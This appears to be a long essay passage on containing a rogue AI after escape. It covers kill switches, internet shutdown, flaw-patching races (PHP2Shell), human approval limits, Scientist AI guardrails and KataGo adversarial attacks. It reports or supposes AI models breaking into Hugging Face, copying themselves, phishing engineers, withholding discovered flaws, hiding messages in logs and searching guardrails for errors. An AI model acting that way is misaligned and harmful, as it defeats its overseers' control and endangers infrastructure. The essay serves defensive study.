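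A rogue AI is easiest to remove just after it escapes, before it has spare copies. According to Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026), after OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, the company began requiring staff to pause any activity that sets off an AI monitor's alarm, unless they establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. Thirty minutes is about the shortest time that Air and colleagues' models took to make one copy, so the procedure could work if the monitor notices the escape early. OpenAI says its current monitoring would have alerted staff more than a day before the breach.

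Governments may want the power to order such a shutdown themselves. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) describes a US bill that would require companies to be able to shut down their most powerful AI systems, and would let the Department of Homeland Security order them to do so. A company that defied an emergency order could face penalties of up to $20 million a day. The bill was still in committee in late November 2026. It covers systems that companies offer to others and excludes incidents during structured testing. The Hugging Face breach began in a test of an unreleased model, so the bill might not have covered it. An order to the developer also would not stop copies on other people's machines.

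A shutdown mechanism built into AI chips could stop copies of a rogue AI. Axios describes a 2024 proposal by the Center for a New American Security, a US think tank, for chips that run only with a valid authorization. If the authorizations expired regularly, the AI would lose its computing power even on servers nobody had identified. But the countries with access to advanced chips would have to agree to build in the mechanism, and engineers would have to make it much harder to bypass than existing versions. Older chips would still run without authorization.

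Shutting down the whole internet is much harder than cutting off a data center. Vermeer examines three ways to do it:

- **Stop the directory.** The domain name system translates names such as a company's web address into the numbers that computers use. Twelve organizations run its central servers, nine of them with headquarters in the United States. But other computers store copies of the directory, so most lookups would keep working for about a day, and an AI could use the numbers directly.
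- **Withdraw the routes.** The largest network operators could stop announcing which paths data should take. Nearly all of them would have to act at once, and many are outside the United States.
- **Disconnect the equipment.** There are more than 1,500 exchange points, where networks connect to one another, and over 600 active or planned undersea cables. Disabling the 10 to 20 biggest exchange points and key groups of cables would probably disrupt most traffic, but private links and satellites would remain.

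The most extreme option is to detonate nuclear weapons at high altitude, so that the electromagnetic pulse damages electronics on the ground. One detonation produces a strong pulse over about 100,000 square kilometres, so covering a tenth of the world's land would take about 150. A metal-clad building without windows reduces the field inside by a factor of ten, so some data centers might survive while the power grid failed. Other nuclear powers could also mistake the detonations for the start of a war and retaliate.

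Vermeer concludes that none of these options is likely to be reliable. He considers AI tools more likely to work than a pulse or an internet shutdown, but calls them highly speculative. He deliberately left out local measures such as cutting power to a data center, which he notes would probably be better than a pulse when people know where the AI is. His ranking is therefore no reason to prefer a hunter/killer AI to cutting the power.

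In Vermeer's example, AI tools attack the rogue AI first and an internet shutdown follows, while Gruetzemacher would restrict the infrastructure first. But under Gruetzemacher's order, a hunter that travels over the internet can't reach copies on disconnected networks.

But defenders could clean and reconnect those networks one at a time. The owner of each network would let the removal program in, perhaps on a disk that a technician carries from machine to machine, so the program wouldn't need to break in or spread by itself. It would still need to recognize hidden copies, which may take a very capable model, but the technician could decide whether to delete them. This approach removes much of Vermeer's dilemma wherever owners cooperate. It doesn't help with a server whose owner refuses, or one that nobody knows about.

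## The race between finding, fixing and exploiting flaws

An AI that spreads to other people's computers needs a way into each one, usually a stolen password or a software flaw. Attackers and defenders now search for flaws with much the same AI tools, but they may not benefit equally. The attacker needs only one working route and can fail many times before finding it, as long as nobody notices. The defender has to find the flaws, fix them without breaking anything and install the fixes on every machine.

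The defender has advantages too. A company can search its own code before releasing it, while an outsider may never see the source code. The company can also put a second barrier behind the first. And if both sides find the same flaw, the attacker can no longer use it once the defender has fixed it.

### How the balance shifts as both sides invest more

The offense-defense balance is how much a defender must spend to offset a given amount of spending by an attacker. Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019) argue in *How does the offense-defense balance scale?* that this balance changes as both sides spend more. People often treat it as a fixed ratio, such as three to one.

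One of their models concerns zero-days. A system has N flaws. The attacker finds A of them at random, and the defender finds and repairs D of them, also at random. The defender has missed a share (N − D)/N of the attacker's finds, so:

expected zero-days = A × (N − D) ÷ N

With ten flaws and equal effort on both sides, the results are:

| Flaws that each side finds | Zero-days the attacker can expect |
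|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 |
| 3 | 2.1 |
| 5 | 2.5 |
| 7 | 2.1 |
| 9 | 0.9 |
| 10 | 0 |

When both sides have searched little, their random searches rarely turn up the same flaw, so nearly everything the attacker finds still works and more searching by both sides helps the attacker. Once the defender has found more than half of the flaws, more searching by both sides helps the defender. The attacker also has to find more flaws as the defender repairs more. To expect one zero-day, an attacker has to find only two of the ten flaws if the defender has repaired five, but all ten if the defender has repaired nine.

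Garfinkel and Dafoe find the same pattern in ground invasions. An army that covers only half its border leaves gaps where the invader can concentrate its forces, so covering the whole border is much more than twice as valuable as covering half. France did not extend its Maginot Line along the Belgian border, partly because of the cost, and Germany took advantage of the gap. With twice the resources on both sides, the defense might have done notably better.

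The zero-day model assumes that the two searches are independent, effort produces discoveries at a steady rate, and nobody adds new flaws. Garfinkel and Dafoe report that the pattern holds under reasonable changes to these assumptions. For example, if both sides' tools tend to find the same flaws, the defender does better.

New flaws can still keep defenders from reaching the favorable end of the curve. Suppose developers add ten flaws to a program each month and defenders repair a fifth of those present. The number of flaws settles at 50, because defenders then repair ten a month, as many as developers add. If AI doubles both rates, the number still settles at 50. Garfinkel and Dafoe therefore expect automated discovery to favor defense decisively only if defenders can find a large majority of the flaws faster than developers add new ones. They consider the short-term effect ambiguous.

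### Disagreement about the effect of AI

Recent expert views differ mainly in emphasis. Tyler Nighswander of Theori told Cybersecurity Dive that AI can now do in hours a security assessment that used to take several people six months. Andrew Carney of DARPA is very optimistic about what this will do for defenders. Nick Reese, a former technology policy director at the US Department of Homeland Security, points out that the same tools could give attackers an advantage. US officials believe that intruders already used an AI framework called ARTEX in recent breaches of systems at the CIA, the FBI and the Department of Agriculture (Bosch, 2026, *China-Linked Hackers Suspected in AI-Assisted Breaches of Federal Agencies*).

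An older dispute is whether technology changes the balance much at all. Tabarrok (2023), in *The Offense-Defense Balance Rarely Changes*, doubts that it does, partly because deaths in conflict show no clear long-run trend. A reply, *Thoughts on "The Offense-Defense Balance Rarely Changes"*, accepts that the missing trend is interesting but objects that deaths in conflict don't measure the balance. The objection seems right, because the number of deaths also depends on how often people choose to fight. A rogue AI may be harder to deter than people are.

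Defenders of large programs do not yet seem to be near the favorable end of Garfinkel and Dafoe's curve. In radare2, for example, a second AI tool found hundreds of flaws that the first had missed. Defenders of small programs may already be there, because capable tools can examine all of the code many times.

### The chance that one usable flaw remains

An average number of zero-days doesn't tell a defender how likely a break-in is. Suppose that a system has N flaws, that the attacker finds each with probability q, and that the defender fixes each in time with probability p. If these events are all independent, any one flaw is usable with probability q(1 − p), and the chance that at least one usable flaw remains is:

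1 − (1 − q(1 − p))^N

| Flaws (N) | Attacker finds each (q) | Defender fixes each in time (p) | Chance of a usable flaw |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10% | 90% | 63% |
| 100 | 10% | 99% | 10% |
| 10 | 10% | 90% | 10% |
| 100 | 20% | 90% | 87% |
| 100 | 99% | 99% | 63% |

The risk depends mostly on the expected number of usable flaws, N × q × (1 − p), where N is the number of flaws, q is the attacker's chance of finding each one, and p is the share defenders fix in time. Raising that share from 90 to 99 percent helps about as much as cutting the number of flaws from 100 to 10. Defenders might cut the number by removing unneeded features or using verified software. If better tools double the attacker's chance of finding each flaw, defenders have to halve the share they leave unfixed to keep the risk the same.

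In the last row, each side's tools handle 99 percent of the flaws, and the attacker still has a 63 percent chance of getting in. With a hundred flaws and equal tools, the defender is fairly safe only when both sides are almost perfect.

A flaw counts as fixed in time only if defenders find it, repair it and install the repair before an attack. Suppose they find and repair 95 percent of the flaws but install only 80 percent of the repairs in time. Then p is 0.95 × 0.8, or 76 percent, and an attacker who finds 10 percent of the hundred flaws has a 91 percent chance of getting in. In this example, faster installation helps much more than a better search. Installing 95 percent of the repairs in time would lower the attacker's chance to 62 percent, while finding and repairing every flaw would lower it only to 87 percent.

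Using several barriers can compensate for the weaknesses of each one. An attacker with a 63 percent chance of getting through each of three independent layers will get through all three only 25 percent of the time.

This calculation can understate the risk from a general attacker, which can look for something the layers share, such as an operating system, a supplier or an administrator. At the power utility, it might persuade an engineer to reveal a password that works for the remote login, the office network and the control equipment. If it has a 20 percent chance of finding such a shortcut, its overall chance of success rises from 25 to 40 percent. An attack program that can exploit only one kind of software flaw could not persuade the engineer. Defenders can make the layers more independent by using different software, suppliers and staff for each, but this gives them more to maintain.

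### The PHP flaws of October 2026

PHP is a programming language that runs about 70 percent of websites. In October 2026 its developers released emergency fixes for two critical flaws, together known as PHP2Shell. The PHP Foundation's *Today's PHP Security Release, and How We're Strengthening PHP Security* (2026) describes both. In one, a request that used up PHP's allowed memory at a particular moment could cause PHP to leave half-finished internal data behind and later treat it as valid. In the other, a fatal error could leave PHP pointing at memory that belonged to an earlier request. Under the right conditions, an attacker could use either flaw to run code on a server without logging in.

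A PHP developer had noticed the first signs of the memory problem in 2024, while fixing another problem that an outside audit had found. The security team worked out several possible repairs, but each risked breaking existing programs, creating new ways to crash servers or requiring changes to many third-party extensions. The team made decisions by consensus, and nobody had demonstrated an attack, so the work stalled and restarted for months. The defenders lost a lead of about two years because they couldn't agree on a repair, and the foundation calls the delay a structural failure.

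AI helped show how serious the problem was. The security firm Calif began auditing PHP on 30 July 2026 as part of OpenAI's Patch the Planet program and reported a working attack on 11 August. OpenAI independently reported the same root cause that day. Another company, Wiz, sent a report on 24 August.

This is some evidence that modern tools tend to find the same flaws, which by Garfinkel and Dafoe's analysis should help defenders. But in their model, a flaw becomes harmless as soon as the defender finds it. In practice, shared discoveries help defenders only if the repair is quick. The PHP team released the public repair 71 days after Calif's report, and an attacker with similar tools could have found the flaw during that time.

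The team first gave the fixes secretly to the largest web hosts, according to *PHP had a rough week for security* (Whittaker, 2026). The flaws' identification numbers began circulating online on 20 October, two days before the planned release, and PHP released the fixes a day early. *The PHP Podcast 2026.10.22* (PHP Architect, 2026) recounts that a developer published the code at 6:30 a.m. after four hours of sleep, and that governments across Europe started taking servers offline. *PHP2Shell* (Tsai, 2026) collects advice on settings that might reduce the risk in the meantime, along with a PHP developer's warning that only an update would really help.

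Some attackers started before the repair was released. Amazon found an attempt to attack one of its decoys on 17 October, four days before the repair. Whittaker thinks that somebody had either stolen the details or found the flaws independently. OffSeq's *PHP2Shell in the wild* (2026) reports that its decoys received the first suspicious requests about 16 hours before the repair. Arghire's *PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches* (2026) reports that mass activity began shortly after the release. Once a repair is public, attackers can compare the old code with the new to see where to look.

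SC Media UK's *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive* reports that by 26 October, one laboratory's sensors had recorded more than 50,000 attempts from over 600 addresses. A researcher at Perplexity had recorded 35 successful attacks on decoy servers that he had made easy to exploit, but nobody had reported a mass attack.

Real victims soon appeared. *Limited reports of PHP bug exploitation emerge* (Greig, 2026) reported on 29 October that the security firm GreyNoise had seen at least six successful attacks. Another firm, Dream, described a suspected Chinese campaign against servers affiliated with the US government. The intruders adapted the PHP attack to a particular make of firewall and combined it with a Linux flaw to gain full control. *PHP2Shell Attack Roots 25 Servers, Breaches U.S. Government-Affiliated Network* (The Hacker News, 2026) describes the attack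 as AI-assisted. The firewalls were apparently running an outdated operating system, according to *Chinese hackers build PHP2SHELL exploit, use it to root 25 servers* (Fadilpašić, 2026). A firewall is meant to be a separate layer of protection, but these had the same flaw as the websites that firewalls protect.

The emergency repair was also incomplete. On 19 November, PHP fixed seven more critical flaws, one of which came from an incomplete October repair, according to *PHP Patches Seven Critical RCE Vulnerabilities* (Arghire, 2026). Four days later, *phpAfterShell Vulnerability Revives PHP2Shell's Attack Path* (Arghire, 2026) described another flaw that reopened the same attack path.

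Irei (2026), in *PHP2Shell postmortem*, asks whether the alarm was an overreaction. The flaws were hard to exploit, the biggest hosts had the repairs early, and the alarm made many people update, so we can't tell from one case which of these prevented a mass attack. SC Media UK reports that Trail of Bits did manage to build an attack, which its chief executive said worked on ordinary server settings, under load, and gave full control. The company kept it private. A rogue AI with the same skill would have had no reason to do so, so the lack of a mass attack is only weak evidence that the web could withstand a rogue AI.

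### From a published repair to an updated machine

The PHP case gives unusually precise data on how long each stage of the race can take. The last row covers a related flaw, and its dates come from *PHP Readies Critical Security Updates to Patch Another RCE Flaw* (Arghire, 2026).

| Interval | Length |
|---|---|
| First signs of the memory problem to a working attack | About two years |
| Report of a working attack to public repair | 71 days |
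| First known attack attempt to public repair | 4 days |
| Leak to public repair | About a day |
| Public repair to the deadline for US federal agencies to install it | 8 days |
| Public disclosure of a related flaw to its scheduled repair | 27 days |

The time to exploit was negative here because the first known attempt came before the repair. Systems in the AI Cyber Challenge wrote patches in under an hour on average. Even if a machine had written the PHP patch that quickly, most of the 71 days would have remained, because people had to choose between compatibility and safety, test the result and coordinate with the hosts.

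These intervals probably understate the usual delay, because PHP2Shell was famous and had several people working on it full time. Most of the flaws Anthropic had reported to maintainers by early November were still unpatched.

Even a published fix doesn't reach every machine. OffSeq lists PHP versions 5.4 to 8.5 as vulnerable, but the October releases covered only 8.2 to 8.5, with fixes for 7.4, 8.0 and 8.1 provided as source code. Anyone with an older version has to upgrade, which may break programs that depend on it.

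PHP also runs in devices that people seldom think of as computers. Adrian Sanabria, who writes about computer security, mentions 12-year-old home routers, network storage boxes and the web pages that administrators use to manage office equipment. He considers these devices low risk unless they are exposed to untrusted networks, and would update public websites first. That is sensible advice against outside attackers, but it helps less against the agent at the power utility, which can reach such devices once it is inside the office network.

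In the flaw model, p is zero for equipment that nobody updates. If the equipment has twenty flaws and an attacker has a 10 percent chance of finding each one, the chance of finding at least one is 88 percent. The real chance is probably higher, because old flaws are often already public. Cybersecurity Dive reports that much of the computerized machinery in US infrastructure is old and poorly maintained. Finding flaws faster won't make this machinery safer, but its owners can isolate it, put a simple filter in front of it or replace it.

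### Early access to the strongest models

AI developers can give defenders a lead by letting them use a new model before everyone else. The PHP Foundation had PHP scanned with Anthropic's Claude Mythos, and uses an OpenAI tool called Daybreak Red to check reports and attacks. The lead is valuable only if it lasts longer than it takes to repair the flaws and install the repairs. If attackers had gained access to an equally capable model 60 days after Calif's report, for instance, they would have had 11 days to find and exploit the flaw before any public repair existed.

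Early access also has drawbacks. The developer has to choose who receives it, and may give low priority to a small software project or a rural power utility. Defenders come to depend on a few companies. A leak becomes more likely as more people learn about unrepaired flaws, though sharing the PHP repairs with large hosts seems to have done more good than harm.

Early access to a new model gives defenders a lead over people with older models, but it may give them none over a rogue AI that is itself the newest model. Criminals have to wait for a new model to become available, steal it or build their own, while a model that escapes during testing has its abilities from the start. An unreleased model carried out most of the attack on Hugging Face, so an outside defender could not have used it first.

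Developers could reduce this disadvantage by having each new model search critical software for flaws in a closed environment before giving it wider access. A misaligned model might withhold its best discoveries. Older models and people could check the flaws it reported, but they could not easily notice that it had left some out.

### More computing power

Defenders can also search harder. In Garfinkel and Dafoe's model, if an attacker's effort finds 10 of 100 flaws, a defender who puts in the same effort leaves the attacker with nine zero-days on average, and one who puts in nine times as much leaves it with one. Governments and large companies could probably outspend a rogue AI, but their advantage would be smaller than in the model because each further flaw is usually harder to find.

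Searching for flaws can also waste money. Trent Brunson of Trail of Bits told Cybersecurity Dive that a company might unknowingly spend $50,000 to $75,000 on a commercial model and get reports of little value. That is a serious expense for a small utility, though modest compared with the damage from a blackout.

People then have to deal with the results. Between 1 July and mid-October 2026, the PHP security team published 15 vulnerabilities and worked through more than 100 reports that were invalid, duplicates or impossible to reproduce. AI helps group and test the reports, but a person makes every decision. *How the PHP Security Team Handles Your Reports* (Daubois, 2026) describes a small group of volunteers and contractors who read each report and try to reproduce it before giving a verdict. Whittaker notes that the number of reports is rising while that of contributors stays about the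 same.

Extra computing power would help this team more if it were used to reproduce attacks and test repairs. Money for maintainers may help even more. The PHP Foundation believes that several people could not have worked full time on the October repairs without its funding.

### Automatic updates

Automatic updates speed up installation, the step with the largest gain in the flaw model. An updater is a narrow program that checks where a file came from, installs it and restarts the software without asking anyone. Phones and web browsers already update largely this way, but many servers don't because their owners want to test an update before relying on it.

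They have good reason to be careful. In July 2024, a faulty automatic update to CrowdStrike's security software crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, disrupting airlines and hospitals. That was an accident, and an attacker who takes over an update system can do worse. In 2020, SolarWinds, which makes network management software, learned that intruders had hidden a backdoor in its updates and that thousands of its customers had installed them. A rogue AI that did the same could use the defenders' own machines to distribute its code.

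Suppliers can limit both dangers by requiring several people to approve a release and by sending it to a small share of machines first. If the supplier stops a faulty update after it reaches 1 percent of the machines, the other 99 percent keep working. But a backdoor may stay inactive during the trial, and the remaining machines are exposed until the trial ends. After a leak like the one in October, a supplier might reasonably shorten the trial to an hour.

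The power utility could let its office computers and login gateway update themselves, since it can tolerate an occasional failure there. Letting the control equipment restart whenever a supplier released a new version would be much riskier. Engineers could update that equipment by hand during planned maintenance, but while waiting for maintenance it would run with known flaws for weeks or months, protected mainly by the barriers in front of it.

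## Whether bounded systems can keep up with general agents

Faster repairs and early access to new models help every defender, but a bounded defender also works under limits that a rogue AI doesn't share. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) mentions four ways to make an AI agent less dangerous. Its developers can narrow its knowledge, restrict its actions, keep its plans short, or have a person or another system check each action before it takes effect. Some of these limits hinder a defender much more than others.

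### Limits on knowledge, permissions and planning

Drexler lists several ways to control what a model knows. Developers can select its training data, shrink it until it holds little beyond what its task needs, or restart it from a saved copy so that it keeps nothing between jobs.

Narrow knowledge is a serious handicap for a defender because the attacker chooses what kind of attack to make. At the power utility, a monitor trained only on network traffic could notice that an engineer's account logged in at three in the morning, but it couldn't read the email in which the agent, posing as a manager, had asked the engineer to work that night. A monitor that only checks a turbine's speed and temperature needs little other knowledge, but restricting knowledge is a poor way to limit a system that investigates intruders.

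Limits on permissions usually weaken a defender less, because it can be allowed to read without being allowed to change anything. A defender that can read every log knows as much as an unrestricted one and only has to wait for somebody else to act. The delay grows when the defender has to act in order to learn. Suppose it is following an intruder through twelve computers and has to install a sensor on each one before it knows where to look next. If every installation needs a request that takes five minutes, the search takes at least an hour. The utility could avoid most of that delay by letting the defender install sensors freely but change nothing else.

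A system that can plan only a short way ahead can still have a long memory. Suppose the agent tries one password a day on an engineer's account, while an honest engineer mistypes a password about once in ten days. A defender that starts afresh each morning sees one failed login and ignores it. A defender with a month of records sees thirty failures where three would be normal. So defenders need long memories, but most of their responses, such as locking an account or restoring a computer, take minutes and need little planning. People can do the longer planning, such as deciding the order in which to rebuild a network.

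Memory weakens the bound somewhat. Bengio and colleagues argue that a system needs some persistent state to keep track of a goal, and a defender's notes to itself could serve as that state. Keeping those notes in a plain log that people can read and edit seems safer, though a capable misaligned model might hide messages there.

### When review takes longer than the attack

Human approval is the hardest limit to reconcile with speed. Suppose the utility's software needs six minutes to analyse an alarm, and the engineer on call needs another thirty to read the evidence and approve a response. An attack that takes ten minutes would be over long before the engineer decides. Faster software would hardly help, since even instant analysis would only shorten the response from 36 minutes to 30.

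In *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, an essay first published in 2016, the writer Gwern Branwen explains this with Amdahl's law, a rule about speeding up one part of a process. If people account for a share h of the total time and the machine's part becomes s times faster, then:

overall speed-up = 1 ÷ (h + (1 − h) ÷ s)

In the utility's case h is 30/36, so the speed-up can never exceed 1.2. In Branwen's example of a trading program, a person takes half the decision time, so the person and program together can never become more than twice as fast, however good the program gets.

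People therefore have to approve whole classes of action in advance. A useful approval states what triggers the action, how far it may go and when it lapses. The utility might choose these rules, in which all the numbers are invented:

| Action | Trigger | Limit without a person's approval |
|---|---|---|
| Make a user log in again | One suspicious signal | 200 accounts a day |
| Isolate an office computer | Two independent signals | 20 computers at once, for 30 minutes each |
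| Cut the link between the office and the control equipment | An unexplained command and one other signal | 30 minutes, once a day |
| Switch off a power line | None | Never |

The software can now act within seconds, and the engineer uses the thirty minutes to decide whether to extend the isolation. The engineer approves it after it starts but before it has done much harm.

Short interruptions also let the software act on weaker evidence, because a needless one does less harm. If an intrusion does as much harm as 100 hours of outage, isolating a computer for eight hours makes sense only when the alarm has at least a 7 percent chance of being real. Isolating it for half an hour makes sense at a 0.5 percent chance.

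Advance approval works less well against an attacker that knows the rules. If the agent takes over fifty office computers at once, the software can isolate only its limit of twenty, leaving thirty connected. The agent could also trigger false alarms to keep twenty harmless computers offline, which would be a nuisance but much less serious than a blackout. The engineers can raise the limit if they accept a larger possible outage.

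Branwen doubts that human oversight stays meaningful as AI improves. In "advanced chess", where people play with the help of chess programs, people at first chose most of the moves. By around 2007, games were increasingly decided by the human players' mistakes, some as trivial as clicking on the wrong square. Branwen also reports signs that work pressure was leading the overseers of US military drones to approve things without real scrutiny.

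The chess example is only partly relevant, because a chess player has one goal and complete rules, while a utility has to weigh a blackout against a hospital's needs. But it suggests that people are poor at checking thousands of fast decisions. Their attention is better used to set limits. In 2012 a faulty program at Knight Capital, a trading firm, lost about $440 million in 45 minutes. Branwen cites the firm as an example of what happens when competition leaves few people overseeing automated decisions. An automatic limit on losses could have stopped the program without anyone approving each trade.

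### Drexler's case for services

Drexler expects people to give AI direct control of fast, "tactical" actions, such as steering vehicles and launching defensive missiles. He thinks they have much less reason to hand over strategic decisions, where quality matters more than speed. An AI that can make excellent decisions can also suggest excellent options, and a person in a hurry can pick one. People can also deliberate slowly and authorize fast responses in advance. For example, the United States has revised its nuclear strategy over decades, and that strategy includes very rapid counterstrikes.

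This supports the utility's advance approvals. However, Drexler also assumes that surprises requiring a large, unplanned change of strategy at superhuman speed will be rare. That seems reasonable for ordinary competition between companies or countries, but a rogue AI would have a strong reason to create such a surprise. Defenders can partly prepare by approving a safe fallback that doesn't depend on understanding the attack, such as running the control equipment by hand.

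Drexler argues more broadly that general agents offer no compelling value over a collection of task-focused services. People want an AI to drive a car or prove a theorem, and no single service needs every competence. The general ability they need is to develop new services, and that can be a service too. One system could design a detector for a new kind of attack, another could test it, and a third could look for ways around it. The finished detector need not be able to redesign itself. A general agent would have to do all of this work internally, where people couldn't easily test the parts or compare rival proposals.

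The arrangement is slower because separate services have to pass information to one another, and they may lose some of the context. A single agent with all the information could change tactics sooner. Drexler also accepts that no sharp boundary separates safe services from unsafe agents. Services that can build anything can build a general agent, and he expects somebody to do so unless others actively prevent it.

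Drexler had expected specialized systems to provide specialized services, but one language model can translate, write code and answer medical questions. This weakened his argument that general agents would be more complicated to build, and by 2023 he had come to think their development likely. He still knew of no persuasive argument that a powerful single agent would be more valuable or safer than an organized group of task-focused ones.

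### Why agents might outperform tools

Branwen argues that agents will win on both usefulness and intelligence. In Branwen's view, agents are more useful because people want results. A driver would rather be at the destination than have good directions, and a company that waits for people to carry out an AI's advice will lose to one that doesn't.

The argument about intelligence is less obvious. An agent can choose which data to learn from, how long to think and which experiment to try next. Suppose a program crashes on files above a certain size, somewhere between 0 and 1,000 megabytes, and defenders want to find that size to within one megabyte. They would need roughly a thousand tests with files of random sizes, but only ten if they choose each size halfway between the largest file that worked and the smallest that failed, since 2^10 is 1,024.

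Branwen also argues more generally that an agent can behave like a tool by only answering questions. With enough experience, it should therefore do as well as a tool on tasks where actions don't help, and better on tasks where they do.

This is a good reason to let defenders choose their own tests, but a weaker reason to remove their bounds. Branwen's "actions" include choosing which part of an input to examine and how much computing time to use. A bounded defender can do these things inside a closed environment, and it can test responses on a copy of the network. It only gives up experimenting on the live network and the outside world. Those experiments can matter, because a copy never matches the real network exactly, but they are a small part of what Branwen counts as agency. The general argument also compares only performance and assumes that the agent uses its extra freedom for the intended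 goal, which is what people doubt when they fear misalignment.

### What the agents of 2025 and 2026 show

Branwen was right that people would choose agents. *Aren't AIs just tools?* (If Anyone Builds It) observes that AI companies are making AIs agentic because their users want it. The security tools that Microsoft, Google and OpenAI now offer are agents too. A defender who used only question-answering tools would give up most of the best products.

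The prediction about intelligence has a more mixed record. Branwen wrote that a tool trained on a fixed dataset can't raise its own intelligence. But language models gained much of their broad knowledge by predicting existing text, without choosing their data or acting on anything. Branwen later added a note about how well GPT-3, an early language model, could imitate agents after being trained only to predict text. Companies have since used reinforcement learning to turn such models into better agents, so both kinds of training seem to matter.

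Drexler was wrong to expect mainly specialized models, but he was largely right about how AI systems would be structured. The systems that find and repair software flaws divide the work between agents that search, test and patch, and people mostly decide what to release. People adopted agents and then put many of them inside services with fixed tasks, so the predictions of agents and of services turned out to be compatible.

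It is harder to tell whether specialization itself makes a defender better. The general and specialized patching agents used the same broad model and performed almost equally well, which mainly suggests that giving a broad model a narrow role need not reduce its performance much.

Developers will probably remain under pressure to loosen the bounds on their systems. If one security company's agent responds in seconds and another's waits for approval, customers may buy the first after a bad attack. The hunter/killer AI is the extreme case, because it could win only if its owners gave up control of it.

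### Scientist AI

Yoshua Bengio wants to build an AI with very broad knowledge and almost no agency. He and his colleagues divide agency into intelligence, goal-directedness, and the ability to act on the world, and argue that an AI needs all three to be dangerous in the way a rogue agent is. Their proposed system, Scientist AI, would keep the intelligence, but it is meant to have no goals and its only actions would be giving probabilities. One of its main uses would be as a guardrail that estimates how likely another AI's proposed action is to cause harm.

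LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI* explains the design. LawZero is a nonprofit in Montreal where Bengio directs the research. The system would work in four steps:

1. **Sort the data.** Software separates established facts, such as measurements and proven theorems, from things that people have said. If an intruder writes "this is routine maintenance" in a log, the system records only that somebody wrote those words.
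2. **Train a predictor.** The predictor learns to estimate the probability that a statement is true. Its training never rewards it for what happens as a result of its answers. Otherwise it could learn to make predictions come true, like a footballer who predicts a defeat and then plays badly.
3. **Average over explanations.** Suppose two theories fit the evidence equally well, and one gives an action an 80 percent chance of causing harm while the other gives it none. The predictor should answer 40 percent instead of picking one theory.
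4. **Compare the risks.** The predictor estimates the chance of harm with the action and without it. If the action adds too much risk, separate software blocks it.

Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, measure the added risk in log-odds. If p₁ is the chance of harm with the action and p₀ the chance without it, then:

added risk = ln(p₁ ÷ (1 − p₁)) − ln(p₀ ÷ (1 − p₀))

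LawZero gives the example of a user who asks whether certain steps would produce a deadly toxin. The predictor might estimate a 30 percent chance of harm if the software answers. If the chance without an answer were 1 percent, answering would multiply the odds of harm by about 42, and the software would refuse.

Comparing an action with doing nothing is useful for a defender. Suppose the utility's guardrail blocks any action that multiplies the odds of a blackout by more than ten. On a quiet day, cutting the link to the control equipment might raise the chance of a blackout from 0.1 to 2 percent. That multiplies the odds by about 20, so the guardrail would block it. During an attack, the same action might lower the chance from 40 to 10 percent, and the guardrail would allow it. One rule can therefore permit drastic action in an emergency without always permitting it, provided the probabilities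 are roughly right and arrive within seconds.

Since 2025 the theory has advanced further than the product. The 2026 paper proves that, under stated assumptions, training is very unlikely to produce a predictor with dangerous hidden goals. The intuition is that serious harm would require the predictor to underestimate danger in a coordinated way across many answers, and nothing in the training pushes it to do so. If harm required twenty separate errors, each with an independent 10 percent chance of happening by accident, all twenty would occur together once in a hundred billion billion cases. A shared cause could make that combination far more likely. The paper also states requirements for sorting the data but doesn't give a finished method.

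Patriquin (2026), in *The small team in Montreal trying to save the world from AI*, reports that LawZero had about 40 staff in July and no settled product. Its immediate goal was to build a guardrail for other companies' models. Later that month, LawZero (2026) announced that the chip company NVIDIA had donated computing resources for training and testing the main components at scale. According to the notes to Rob Wiblin's April interview with Bengio, LawZero had raised about $35 million, while a full-scale model would cost billions. Critics quoted there fear that it will come too late to matter. Bengio answers that with stakes this high, people should try several approaches, even without a guarantee.

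### A predictor used in a loop

A predictor with no goals can provide the intelligence for an agent if a simple program adds a goal and the ability to act. The program could query the predictor for the action most likely to achieve the goal, take that action, report what happened and repeat the process. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that a user could create such an agent deliberately or by accident.

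Bengio now intends to turn the predictor into an agent deliberately. He told Wiblin that one could do this by asking the predictor how likely an action is to achieve both the user's goal and a safety goal. He believes that such an agent could have the same kind of guarantees as the predictor. But the proof published in 2026 covers only the predictor, and LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) states that the proof doesn't by itself cover larger agentic systems, deliberate misuse or honest one-off mistakes. At a power utility, one honest mistake about a switching command could cause a blackout.

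Carrying out an AI's plan can also create an agent. *Some thoughts on Bengio's Scientist AI* points out that an AI asked how to cure cancer could list steps that include building an agent to do it. *Tools want to become agents* gives a reason to expect this. The best plan uses the available resources effectively, and the AI may be its owner's most effective resource.

These objections are stronger against a system that writes plans than against one that only judges them. A system asked whether a command would cause a blackout can answer with a number, which leaves little room for a plan. LawZero separates the two jobs by having a neutral estimator check ideas a generator proposes. The program connecting them can be short enough for people to read, and people can stop it at any time.

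The estimator's mistakes become dangerous when an agent searches for them. Suppose a guardrail wrongly approves one dangerous action in a thousand. If a misaligned agent tries 2,000 different dangerous actions and the errors are independent, the chance that at least one gets through is about 86 percent. If the software shuts the agent down after ten refusals, that chance falls to about 1 percent. Counting refusals needs no intelligence, and it may add more safety than a somewhat better estimator.

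Bengio and colleagues also require a guardrail to be at least as capable as the AI it guards, so Scientist AI would have to be a very broad bounded system rather than a cheap, specialized tool. A guardrail also works only if the AI's actions pass through it, and a rogue AI on rented servers won't submit its actions for approval. The purchasing company in the invented example could have used a guardrail to block its agent from copying its own weights, and the utility could use one to check its defending agent, but neither guardrail could stop commands the rogue agent issues elsewhere.

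### The gap in superhuman Go programs

Experiments with the board game Go show that a search can find mistakes in an extremely capable system. In 2022, researchers led by Tony Wang and Adam Gleave trained a program to attack KataGo, a Go program far stronger than any human player. The attacker practised against a fixed copy of KataGo and won more than 97 percent of games against KataGo at superhuman settings.

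The attacker didn't play Go well, but it beat KataGo by getting it to build a large ring of stones around one of the attacker's groups and then surrounding the ring. KataGo didn't detect the danger to the ring until it was too late. The trick also worked against other leading programs. Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur player on the research team, used it to win 14 of 15 games against a top program without a computer's help.

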